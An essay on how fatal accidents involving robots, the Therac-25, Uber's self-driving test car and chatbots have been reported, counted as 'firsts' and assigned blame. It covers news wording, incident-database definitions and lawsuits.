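Robert Williams had been dead for nearly three years when UPI called Urada the first person killed by a robot, but nobody seems to have publicly described Williams's death that way before the trial. Later writers rely on reports of the August 1983 verdict, and none of the retellings discussed below cites a newspaper from 1979. A local paper may have covered the accident, but probably as an ordinary factory death. If there had been a story going around about a robot killing a worker at Ford, journalists writing about Urada would have had a good chance of hearing it.

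By the time of the verdict, reporters were using the word "robot", some much more than others. The AP story in The Michigan Daily uses it only in the headline and opening sentence, then describes a "five-story machine" with one-ton carts and says the arm of "one of those units" hit Williams. Kiska (1983), in *Robot Firm Liable in Death*, wrote about a robot throughout, describing it as too slow and saying it smashed its arm into Williams's head and continued to work silently. Litton's spokesman called the machine "our equipment".

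The choice between "hit" and "smashed" may also have mattered. *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting* (Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, 2019) describes a pair of experiments from the 1970s in which people watched films of car collisions. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave higher speeds than those who heard "hit". A week later, they were also more likely to remember broken glass, though the film had shown none. Kiska's readers had not seen the accident, but they probably imagined a more violent one than AP's readers did.

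Paul Rosen, one of the family's lawyers, told AP, "The question, I guess, is, 'Who serves who?'" He warned against going back to the industrial revolution's idea that people are expendable. His comments made the case about people and machines in general rather than a missing alarm, although the jury only had to decide whether one company had sold an unsafe product or been negligent.

Neither report called Williams the first person killed by a robot. The only record Kiska mentioned was the size of the award.

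### Which death came first?

In 1985 CDC called the die-casting death of July 1984 the first documented robot-related fatality in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". But a jury in the same state had ruled on Williams's death eleven months before the die-casting operator died, and The New York Times had reported the award under a headline containing "Killing by Robot". In 1986 Sanderson and colleagues wrote "first publicly documented" instead. This wording is harder to defend because it drops the qualification about what NIOSH knew and adds "publicly", which seems to cover newspaper reports.

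The way NIOSH found its cases probably explains the omission. The county coroner had reported the 1984 death to a federal consumer-safety programme that collected deaths involving products and shared work-related cases with NIOSH. Reporting was voluntary. For earlier deaths, the researchers relied on safety and engineering publications and found four in Japan. Both searches could easily have missed a 1979 death that nobody had recorded as a robot accident.

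NIOSH more likely had not heard of Williams's death than deliberately excluded it, since its researchers would probably have explained leaving out a well-publicised death in the same state. If they did know about it, they may not have considered Litton's system a robot. Sanderson and colleagues used the American trade definition, which requires a "multi-functional" manipulator, and Litton's carts seem to have done only one job.

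Who was first depends on the definition of a robot. If a robot is any programmed machine that moves loads by itself, Williams's death counts, and it came before Urada's. If a robot has to be an arm that a factory can reprogram for different jobs, Urada was the first among the well-known cases, and the die-casting operator may have been the first in the United States.

The broad definition also weakens the claim that Williams was the first person killed by a robot. Other automated storage systems were running before 1979, and an earlier death in any of them would count. Such a death could easily have gone unrecognised, since newspapers took more than four years to describe Williams's as a robot death.

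Even under the narrow definition, Urada may not have been the first person killed by a robot. In 1987 a Japanese official counted ten robot deaths over nine years, a period that began around 1978. If one of them happened near the start, someone else died before Urada and perhaps before Williams. The evidence supports little more than calling either man the "first known" robot death.

### When Williams replaced Urada

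New Scientist in 2003 and The Economist in 2006 still called Urada the first person killed by a robot, more than twenty years after his death. *Anniversary of First Human Killed by a Robot* (The Feature Creep, 2006), a post on an engineers' web forum, marked the anniversary of the die-casting death and called it the first recorded in the United States. An anonymous reader first corrected this in the discussion in March 2009, writing that the first death had been in 1979. Three months later, *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (Zyga, 2009) still named Urada as the first.

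Wired's *Jan. 25, 1979* (2010), an anniversary piece, named the Ford worker, Williams, as the first person killed by a robot. Gizmodo's *The First Robot-on-Human Fatality Was in 1979* credits Wired as a source, so the piece probably helped to spread the claim. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* also names Williams. The entry is undated but cites an accident figure for 2005, so it must have been written later. Most of the shift to Williams therefore seems to have happened between about 2006 and 2010. Old newspapers were becoming searchable online in those years, which may have led people to the 1983 reports.

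The new accounts introduced new mistakes. Georgia Tech's summary of the Wired piece, which quoted one of the university's roboticists, put the plant in Flint, a different Michigan city. Guinness World Records calls the machine a "production-line robot", which avoids the question of whether a storage system counts as a robot. Gizmodo wrote that the robot was gathering scrap and that the family sued "the plant". The last error matters most because it makes Ford the defendant instead of Litton.

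The Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker* states as fact that Williams's death was the first robot death, while Schneier and Ottenheimer's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) calls it "reportedly the first".

### The robot that kept working

In many retellings, the robot kept working after it killed Williams. The earliest known source for this is Kiska's report: "The robot kept operating while Williams lay dead for about 30 minutes." Kiska does not say who supplied this detail. It may have come from trial testimony or from the family's lawyers, who supplied other parts of the story. AP's report does not mention it.

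The detail is plausible, because Litton's system had several carts and nobody has described a device that would have stopped them when one hit a person. But "kept operating" may mean only that the storage system as a whole kept running, perhaps with other carts fetching parts elsewhere.

HowStuffWorks' *First Killer Robot Was Around Back in 1979*, from about 2018, credits the half hour to Knight-Ridder and stays close to Kiska's wording. The headline of a 2026 retelling, IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*, has the robot working above the body for 30 minutes, although the line underneath has Williams lying "nearby". The length of time was unchanged after 43 years, but "over him" has no basis in Kiska's report and makes the machine seem callous. The original detail was already serious because it meant that a one-ton cart could strike a man without anything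 shutting down or anyone noticing.

HowStuffWorks adds the anachronistic explanation that the artificial intelligence of 1979 was not sophisticated enough to prevent the death. An alarm or an interlock would not have needed artificial intelligence.

### The Volkswagen death and the Terminator jokes

On June 29, 2015, a contractor was helping to install a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, when it crushed him against a metal plate. Reports gave his age as 21 or 22. Two days later Sarah O'Connor, who covered employment for the Financial Times, tweeted that a robot had killed a worker at a VW plant. IBTimes UK's *Terminator?* describes how many people sent her jokes because her name is so close to that of Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films, who fights machines trying to wipe out humanity.

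News outlets covered the joke along with the death, as in TimesLIVE's *Robot kills worker in VW plant, tweet goes viral over Terminator connection* (2015). Business Insider's *Robot kills factory worker in Germany* (2015) reported that people online were already calling this the first robot homicide, though Williams had died 36 years earlier. BroBible reproduced a later tweet in which O'Connor wrote, "Somebody died. Let's not forget."

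Writers used fiction to explain these deaths from the beginning. The 1982 magazine item on Urada referred to Isaac Asimov's rules for robots, which forbid them to harm people, and Kiska's report on Williams survives on Usenet because somebody posted it in a discussion of the same rules. In the 2006 forum thread, one engineer pointed out that the die-casting operator had died in the year *The Terminator* came out and jokingly asked whether he knew Sarah Connor. Another, who had designed industrial robots, replied that "stupidity" had killed the man, not the robot. In these comments, neither engineer mentioned the employer, which had installed the pole the man died against.

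Sanderson and colleagues thought that treating a robot as more than a machine could be dangerous, because a worker who had nicknamed a robot might think about "teamwork" with it when he should be thinking about safety. Their only evidence that this happened in the die-casting case was the nickname.

The table compares how five accounts describe a death and whom they name.

| Account | What kills the victim | Victim named? | Company named? |
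|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine item on Urada, 1982 | A robot | Yes | No |
| *Beware of robots!*, 1982 | A robot that "went beserk" | No | No |
| AP on the Williams verdict, 1983 | A robot arm | Yes | Ford and Litton |
| CDC on the die-casting death, 1985 | Nothing directly; he "was found pinned" | No | No |
| Business Insider on the Baunatal death, 2015 | A robot | No | Volkswagen |

When a report leaves out the company's name, readers can't easily ask what the company did. Omitting the victim's name may also affect who is remembered. Williams and Urada have each long been called the first person killed by a robot, while the unnamed die-casting operator is now rarely mentioned as a candidate, even though a federal agency supported the claim that he was the first. This is possibly because anniversary articles are easier to write about a named person.

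The Conversation's *Robots can't kill you* objects to the wording of the Volkswagen reports. It argues that robots kill only in the sense that a hurricane or a car does, but that "robot kills worker" makes people think of murder. Readers may then hold the robot responsible and excuse the people who designed, installed and used it. A Volkswagen spokesperson had said that early findings pointed to human error "rather than a problem with the robot". According to the essay, a problem with the robot would also have been somebody's error, such as a mistake in programming or installing it.

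That reply is persuasive, but the essay's preferred headline, "worker killed in robot accident", is not much better. It removes the suggestion of murder but still names nobody who might be responsible. "Contractor dies installing robot at Volkswagen plant" would at least tell readers where to direct their questions. The essay also raised the concern that fear of robots could cut off research funding for artificial intelligence. That did not happen, and by 2023 Schneier and Ottenheimer were writing about an AI boom.

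### The first week of coverage in Tempe

Unlike the Hyogo bureau, the police in Tempe commented almost at once. On March 19, 2018, the day after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, police chief Sylvia Moir said Uber was probably not at fault. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported that Moir based this on video from the car, which seemed to shift the blame to Herzberg. In early accounts, police described her as appearing "out of the shadows" and "like a flash", and emphasised that she was not in a crosswalk.

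The police then released the video, and many people drew the opposite conclusion from it. Streetsblog NYC's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) argued that the images should alarm anyone who lived where such cars were being tested. *Scrutiny Turns Toward Uber After First Pedestrian Death by Autonomous Vehicle* (Dawid, 2018) reported that attention had moved to the technology and the company by the end of the month.

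The footage could support both views. The road looks so dark in one video that the crash seems unavoidable, while the other video shows the operator looking down. People reading the news that week could not have known that the road was much brighter than it looked on camera.

Reporters also looked into the operator's past. Splinter's *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* criticised a Wall Street Journal headline about her prior record, calling the record "completely unrelated" to the crash. The criticism seems fair, since the headline encouraged readers to attribute the death to her character before anyone had established what she was doing in the car.

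### How newspapers describe ordinary crashes

Much of this was normal for American crash reporting. Ralph and colleagues analysed 200 local news articles about crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, all from February and March 2018, the period that includes Herzberg's death. They coded the 416 sentences that described a crash.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences with no agent, such as "a pedestrian was hit" | 35% |
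| Sentences with an agent that focus on the pedestrian or cyclist | 74% |
| Mentions of a car or driver that refer to the vehicle, not the person | 81% |
| Articles that never mention a driver | 27% |
| Articles that suggest the victim could have acted differently | About a third |
| Articles that quote a planner, traffic engineer or other road-safety expert | None |

The most common suggestion about the victim was that they had been "jaywalking" or crossing outside a crosswalk. No article gave the distance to the nearest crosswalk. Almost all the information came from the police, who usually avoid implicating drivers they have not charged. The researchers attributed the pattern to short deadlines, dependence on the police and perhaps the fact that many reporters drive. They did not think journalists were trying to blame victims.

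The sample is small and may not represent the whole country. The coders also often disagreed about whether an article contained a suggestion about the victim, so the figure of a third is rough. But the other differences are large enough that modest errors would not change the overall findings.

Wording like this can affect readers' opinions. Streetsblog SF's *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019) cites an experiment in which people read different versions of a crash report. They blamed the driver more when the text focused on the driver instead of the pedestrian. Adding wider context slightly reduced blame on the driver, increased blame on other factors, and raised support for better pedestrian infrastructure.

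WLRN's 2019 headline about the Tempe crash said that the Uber "did not recognize" a "jaywalking pedestrian". This describes both a failure of Uber's software and an offence by the victim, and some readers will mainly notice the offence. "Jaywalking" is legally accurate, but it leaves out the brick path on the median that seemed to invite people to cross.

Ralph and colleagues suggest that reporters test a sentence by replacing "vehicle" with "hammer". "A hammer struck a pedestrian" sounds ridiculous because somebody has to swing a hammer. The test works less well for Uber's car. Software was steering, so "a self-driving car struck a pedestrian" is closer to the literal truth, and it sounds complete without mentioning a driver. But people at Uber had decided how the software would respond to pedestrians, so the sentence can obscure the company's role as much as "a car struck a pedestrian"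 obscures a driver's.

### Another dispute about a first

Herzberg was widely described as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies a 2016 crash as the first recorded fatality involving one. In that crash, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and the car's owner died. Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it, so whether this was the first such death depends on what counts as self-driving, much as whether Williams was the first person killed by a robot depends on what counts as a robot.

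News coverage often did little to answer that question. Five German newspapers and news sites published 359 articles on autonomous driving between May 2017 and October 2018. The articles used about 350 different terms for it, and 42% did not mention how much the car could do without a driver. Their headlines became more negative in the two weeks after an accident.

The NTSB's November 2019 report on the Tempe crash gave reporters far better information, but headlines still had to be short. The State Press, the student newspaper at nearby Arizona State University, summarized the findings under the headline *Uber operator mostly at fault for 2018 crash, report shows* (2019). The board had not divided fault into shares, but the headline is an understandable reading of its statement of probable cause, which listed the operator first.

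Lauren Smiley of Wired spent four years on the story of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* presents the result as an example of what journalists can gain by returning to a story that others dropped after a few days. Smiley could draw on the board's published evidence, which nobody writing in March 2018 had.

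## Teaching cases, incident databases and AI policy debates

Journalists have mostly been the ones to keep retelling the factory deaths, while university teachers have kept the Therac-25 accidents in use as a teaching case. *Case Study*, a US Air Force Academy (USAFA) lesson, takes about four hours, most of it for reading a chapter by Leveson. University of Notre Dame's *Therac-25 Analysis* pairs the accidents with a professional code of ethics and recommends textbooks, including Leveson's *Safeware* (1995), which covers them in 33 pages. *Therac-25*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, includes the question of when regulators should give a modified device a full review. In *Lab*, by Creel, Troccoli and Zelenski, students end a Stanford course by allocating responsibility for the deaths.

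The Therac-25 case probably became standard because few others are documented in as much detail. Leveson and Turner complained that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes it hard to learn the causes of serious engineering mistakes. Students can use their article to trace a fatal error to a one-byte counter, but nobody can do the same for the machines that killed Williams and Urada.

### The long version and the short one

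In *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis*, Huff warns students about the "trap of finding a single point of blame", such as the programmer. Students who blame only the programmer would miss poor maintenance at the clinics, gaps in the reporting rules and AECL's misleading tests. Leveson and Turner reached a similar conclusion, but summaries of the case are less consistent on this point.

| Account | Cause given in the summary |
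|---|---|
| Stanford lab by Creel and colleagues | A race condition |
| Huff and Brown, in *Integrating Ethics into a Computing Curriculum* | Poor software design |
| *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents (Abstract)*, a summary by Philip Sarin | Mainly software errors and poor engineering practice |
| *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), about a medical physicist's experience | Bugs, a poor interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down for good |
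| 3DTested's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* | One software bug |

Two of the five accounts mention only a single bug as the cause, though the Stanford page is just a one-line description of a lesson with wider aims. Five accounts are too few to show how common this single-bug explanation is. But it is wrong even about the software, because the race condition explains only the two overdoses at Tyler.

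A student who hears only about the bug may conclude that programmers should be more careful, without learning about the missing interlocks or the neglected injury reports.

Huff and Brown also argue that it is anachronistic to fault AECL's programmers for not preventing race conditions, because people understood them poorly in the 1970s, although this does not excuse the company's other errors. The dates give this some support, since AECL carried over parts of the program from an earlier machine around 1976, according to MIT's course reading *Therac-25 software development and design*. But computer scientists had published methods for coordinating simultaneous tasks in the 1960s. Even if the programming was excusable in 1976, AECL had years to review the old code before it began relying on it to keep patients safe.

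### The Case of the Killer Robot

Richard Epstein, of West Chester University in Pennsylvania, invented a robot death for his teaching case *The Case of the Killer Robot*. The work, with copyright dates of 1989 and 1994, consists of seven newspaper articles, a journal article and a magazine interview, all fictional. A robot's arm swings out of control and kills its operator, Bart Matthews. The prosecutor charges Randy Samuels, a programmer at the robot's manufacturer, with manslaughter. Samuels had misread the dots in a handwritten formula as bars, so he programmed averages instead of rates of change.

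The first article makes Samuels look plainly guilty. Each of the later ones brings in someone else or complicates the picture.

| Document | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 2. Stress | A division chief threatened that "heads would roll" if the software was late |
| 3. Personality | Samuels reacted badly to criticism, so colleagues hesitated to raise concerns |
| 4. Method | The company's president saved money by appointing a manager with no robotics experience, who then fired a critic |
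| 5. Contract | The firm had promised a safe robot and 40 hours of operator training, but gave about eight |
| 6. Interface | The screen design kept Matthews from stopping the robot |
| 7 and 8. Testing | A tester had faked results to save her colleagues' jobs |
| 9. Interview | An ethics professor discusses individual and corporate responsibility |

The interface article most closely parallels the Therac-25. The warning appeared in green, without the sound that accompanied every other error. Stopping the robot took six menu choices, and Matthews's keystrokes did not register because the Num Lock key was on. When he died, the manual was open at the index entry for error messages.

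Epstein also makes fun of the experts. The interface specialist, who keeps advertising his own books, blames the interface designer more than the programmer. The specialist in programmers' psychology finds a problem with Samuels's personality. Real investigators also tend to find the kind of fault they know how to look for.

In the real cases, no prosecutor charged a programmer. Epstein's story also leaves out the hardest question for students about the factory deaths, which is how much it matters if the worker broke a rule, for example by climbing a fence to clear a jam. Matthews broke no rule and was standing where his job required. Teachers can still easily get the original story, and RHUL CS Projects' *About this site* offers colleges a website edition.

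### Who appears in the AI Incident Database

Epstein wrote for future programmers, while Sean McGregor wanted working developers to have a record of real failures. He pointed out in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the aviation industry records its accidents and learns from them, while companies building intelligent systems had no "collective memory" and kept repeating mistakes. The resulting AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its website encourages people to submit one "when in doubt".

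*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. An incident is a specific event in which an AI system played an important part in an alleged harm or near miss. Editors test for causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The guide defines AI as abilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as perception, prediction and classification. The developer is whoever built or supplied the system, and the deployer is whoever chose, authorised or operated it. Atherton and McGregor warn that an entry is not a finding of legal liability.

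Of the four best-known cases, only Tempe seems to have its own entry in the database. The Independent describes a 1983 Soviet false alarm as the database's first incident, which suggests that the earlier deaths of Williams and Urada are missing. The Therac-25 does not appear to be there either. These cases may be absent because nobody submitted them, not because an editor rejected them. In the table, only the roles for Herzberg's death come from the database. The others show how the 2026 definitions would probably apply.

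| Case | Own entry? | Would it qualify? | Developer | Deployer | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, 1979 | Apparently not | Probably not | Litton | Ford | Williams |
| Urada, 1981 | Apparently not | Probably not | Kawasaki, under licence from Unimation | Kawasaki | Urada |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Apparently not | Probably not | AECL | The clinics | Six patients |
| Herzberg, 2018 | Yes, Incident 4 | Yes | Uber | Uber | Herzberg and "Pedestrians" |

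An entry for Williams would name Ford, though no court decided how much of the fault was Ford's. An entry for the Therac-25 would list the clinics alongside AECL, although they could not inspect the program and AECL had told them it was safe. These labels would accurately describe who did what, but a reader could easily take them as accusations.

A news story in the AI Incident Database about the 2015 Volkswagen death mentions Williams and Urada, but wrongly gives 1971 as the year Williams died. Atherton and McGregor tell contributors to preserve a source's wording, which is good archival practice but means that the mistake stays in the database.

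The AI Incident Database's entry for the Tempe crash, *Incident 4*, does not mention Rafaela Vasquez in its fields for developer, deployer and harmed parties. The guide's definition of a deployer could include her, since she operated the car. The guide also allows an "AI system" to include its human operators, which would make her part of the system that caused the harm. Someone who read only these fields would probably blame Uber, whereas the NTSB's probable cause would lead a reader to blame Vasquez first.

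The safety driver is more prominent in the 25 attached reports, six of which have headlines about the programme she was streaming. All 25 come from news outlets or trade publications, and 22 were published in 2018, before the NTSB finished its investigation. The NTSB's report is not among them, although official investigations are the preferred sources under the guide. The first report listed wrongly places Herzberg at a crosswalk.

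The entry also gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk. Software, not an editor, assigned that label as part of a classification. MIT's *Incident View* explains that its data come from a language model that reads the raw reports. The label can look like somebody's judgement about blame, much as OSHA's coding of lockout deaths did.

### When an old machine counts as AI

The AI Incident Database already includes machines that would probably not meet the 2026 definition. One entry covers an ordinary welding robot that killed a worker at a car-parts factory in India, and the database lists "AI" as the main cause there too. It gives the same label to the 1983 false alarm, in which a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, though that system at least had to classify what it detected. If the welding robot belongs in the database, it is hard to see why Kawasaki's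 robot does not.

A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to sort news stories and can be even broader. The OECD's *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025) counts a factory robot as AI because it "uses algorithms to balance and control its movements autonomously". Any computer program uses algorithms, so a loose reading of this test would also cover Litton's carts and the Therac-25, though the test may be reasonable for a machine that has to keep its balance.

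These choices affect the totals. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three incident databases and found more than 50 fatal or nearly fatal incidents involving robots. Many of the machines were not controlled by AI. Industrial robots usually follow conventional programs, and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Adding the 41 American workplace deaths that Layne counted could come close to doubling Tuovinen's figure, even with no new accidents.

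Calling Williams's death an AI harm would also change what people think went wrong. Nobody has reported that Litton's carts could recognise anything, but in a retelling by IFLScience, the machine misidentified him as an object, which implies that better recognition would have saved him.

AI developers still have good reasons to study these deaths. An interlock can stop a machine whether a fixed program or a trained model is directing it, and a person standing behind the machine is in the same danger either way. The old cases are useful for choosing safeguards, but they are poor evidence of how often AI kills people.

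### What the deaths are supposed to prove

Supporters of incident reporting often start with the pedestrian's death in Tempe. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the AI Incident Database, listed it among failures that developers had no organised way to learn from. Tempe is not a very good example, because Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and that some of its operators used their phones. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the database to identify six ways that AI causes harm, and argues that prevention falls short because people don't understand well enough how the risks arise, but Uber's main problem was failing to act on risks it knew about.

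The Therac-25 is a much stronger argument for incident reporting. AECL told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, and a shared register could have shown them that there were some. Tyler might then have kept its machine out of service after Ray Cox's overdose, which would have saved Verdon Kidd. The Therac-25 is the best of these cases for an AI incident database, though it probably falls outside the database's definition of AI.

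Even a register that covered such machines might have left out the most useful warning, the Therac-20's blown fuses. The same programming fault that blew them killed Cox and Kidd. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, and the fuses would fall under that exclusion. This rule keeps out thousands of trivial events, but a manufacturer should keep records of them.

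Other writers cite the deaths to show the limits of human oversight. Banananomics' newsletter *How Software Killed Four People* compares the Therac-25's operators to the "human in the loop" who is supposed to supervise an AI system, and calls them an inadequate fail-safe. They were inadequate mainly because the display misled them. In Tempe, the operator could have seen the danger but was not looking. Better displays and independent sensors could fix a misleading display, but would do little about an operator who is not looking.

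Beacher (2022), in *The deadly case of the Therac-25*, uses the accidents as a warning about medical AI, which has a "black box problem". The comparison is only partly right because, although the Therac-25 was a black box to the hospitals, AECL could read every line of the program. Even the developer of a modern neural network often cannot explain a particular output. The accidents therefore support giving hospitals and regulators more access to the software, but they don't show what to do when the developer can't explain it.

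Schneier and Ottenheimer opened their 2023 article with the deaths of Williams and Urada and argued that the AI boom "only underscores a problem that has existed for years". The two deaths show that a machine can kill someone without being intelligent, and that firms were installing powerful robots before they had worked out how to keep people safe around them. They are weaker evidence for AI-specific rules, since ordinary machine-safety rules would have covered both.

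Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a court can infer fault from the circumstances of a robot accident, without anyone "pointing directly to a faulty line of code". He is responding to the many lawyers who expect robots to strain negligence law because victims will not be able to say what went wrong inside the software. His argument relies on an old rule for accidents that would not normally happen if everyone had been careful, and applying it to robots would put more pressure on manufacturers.

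It fits the first Therac-25 overdoses well. Nobody ever found the error that caused Katie Yarborough's burns, but a careful manufacturer's machine does not normally deliver 75 times the usual dose. It would have helped Michael Payne's estate less, because the evidence pointed to other possible causes, including his own decision to run the robot at full speed.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Tuovinen's 2025 search also found two suicides in which people suspected a chatbot had played a part. Tuovinen considers such cases a particular concern because researchers may understand a chatbot's psychological influence less well than the danger of being hit by a machine.

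The best-known lawsuit is against Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. She alleged that the service's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn parents.

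In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Garcia wanted the app classified as a product because this let her argue that its design was defective, whereas Wanda Holbrook's husband had opposed product classification to avoid Michigan's limit on damages.

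In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the service and broken its terms of use. Prodomax made a similar argument about Holbrook climbing over a wall, and lost because it had built the wall to stop people from doing that. Terms that forbid a use are likewise some evidence that the company foresaw it, though they do not prove that the company could have prevented the death.

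Causation is harder to establish when a suicide is blamed on an AI than in the factory cases. A robot's arm clearly killed Urada, whoever was at fault. A suicide may have many causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's decision to die. The two sides dispute whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, which is the incident database's test.

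The first detailed press accounts drew heavily on the families' legal complaints, just as Kiska's report on Williams drew on his family's lawyers. The complaints quote the conversations, so they have some of the precision of Uber's recordings. But lawyers choose which passages to quote, and even a complete log leaves out most of what was happening in a teenager's life. Headlines about a chatbot driving someone to suicide leave out the company, much as "robot kills worker" does.

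Some earlier ways of assigning blame don't obviously apply here, because there was no safety operator to prosecute and no employer protected from lawsuits. As in the factories, the person closest to the system was the one who died, but a company that blames a child for breaking its rules will get less sympathy than one that blames a trained technician.

There is also no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate a death and publish what the company knew. Most of that information has to come from lawsuits, as it did with the Therac-25, and a settlement can keep it from the public. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any jury had heard their evidence.
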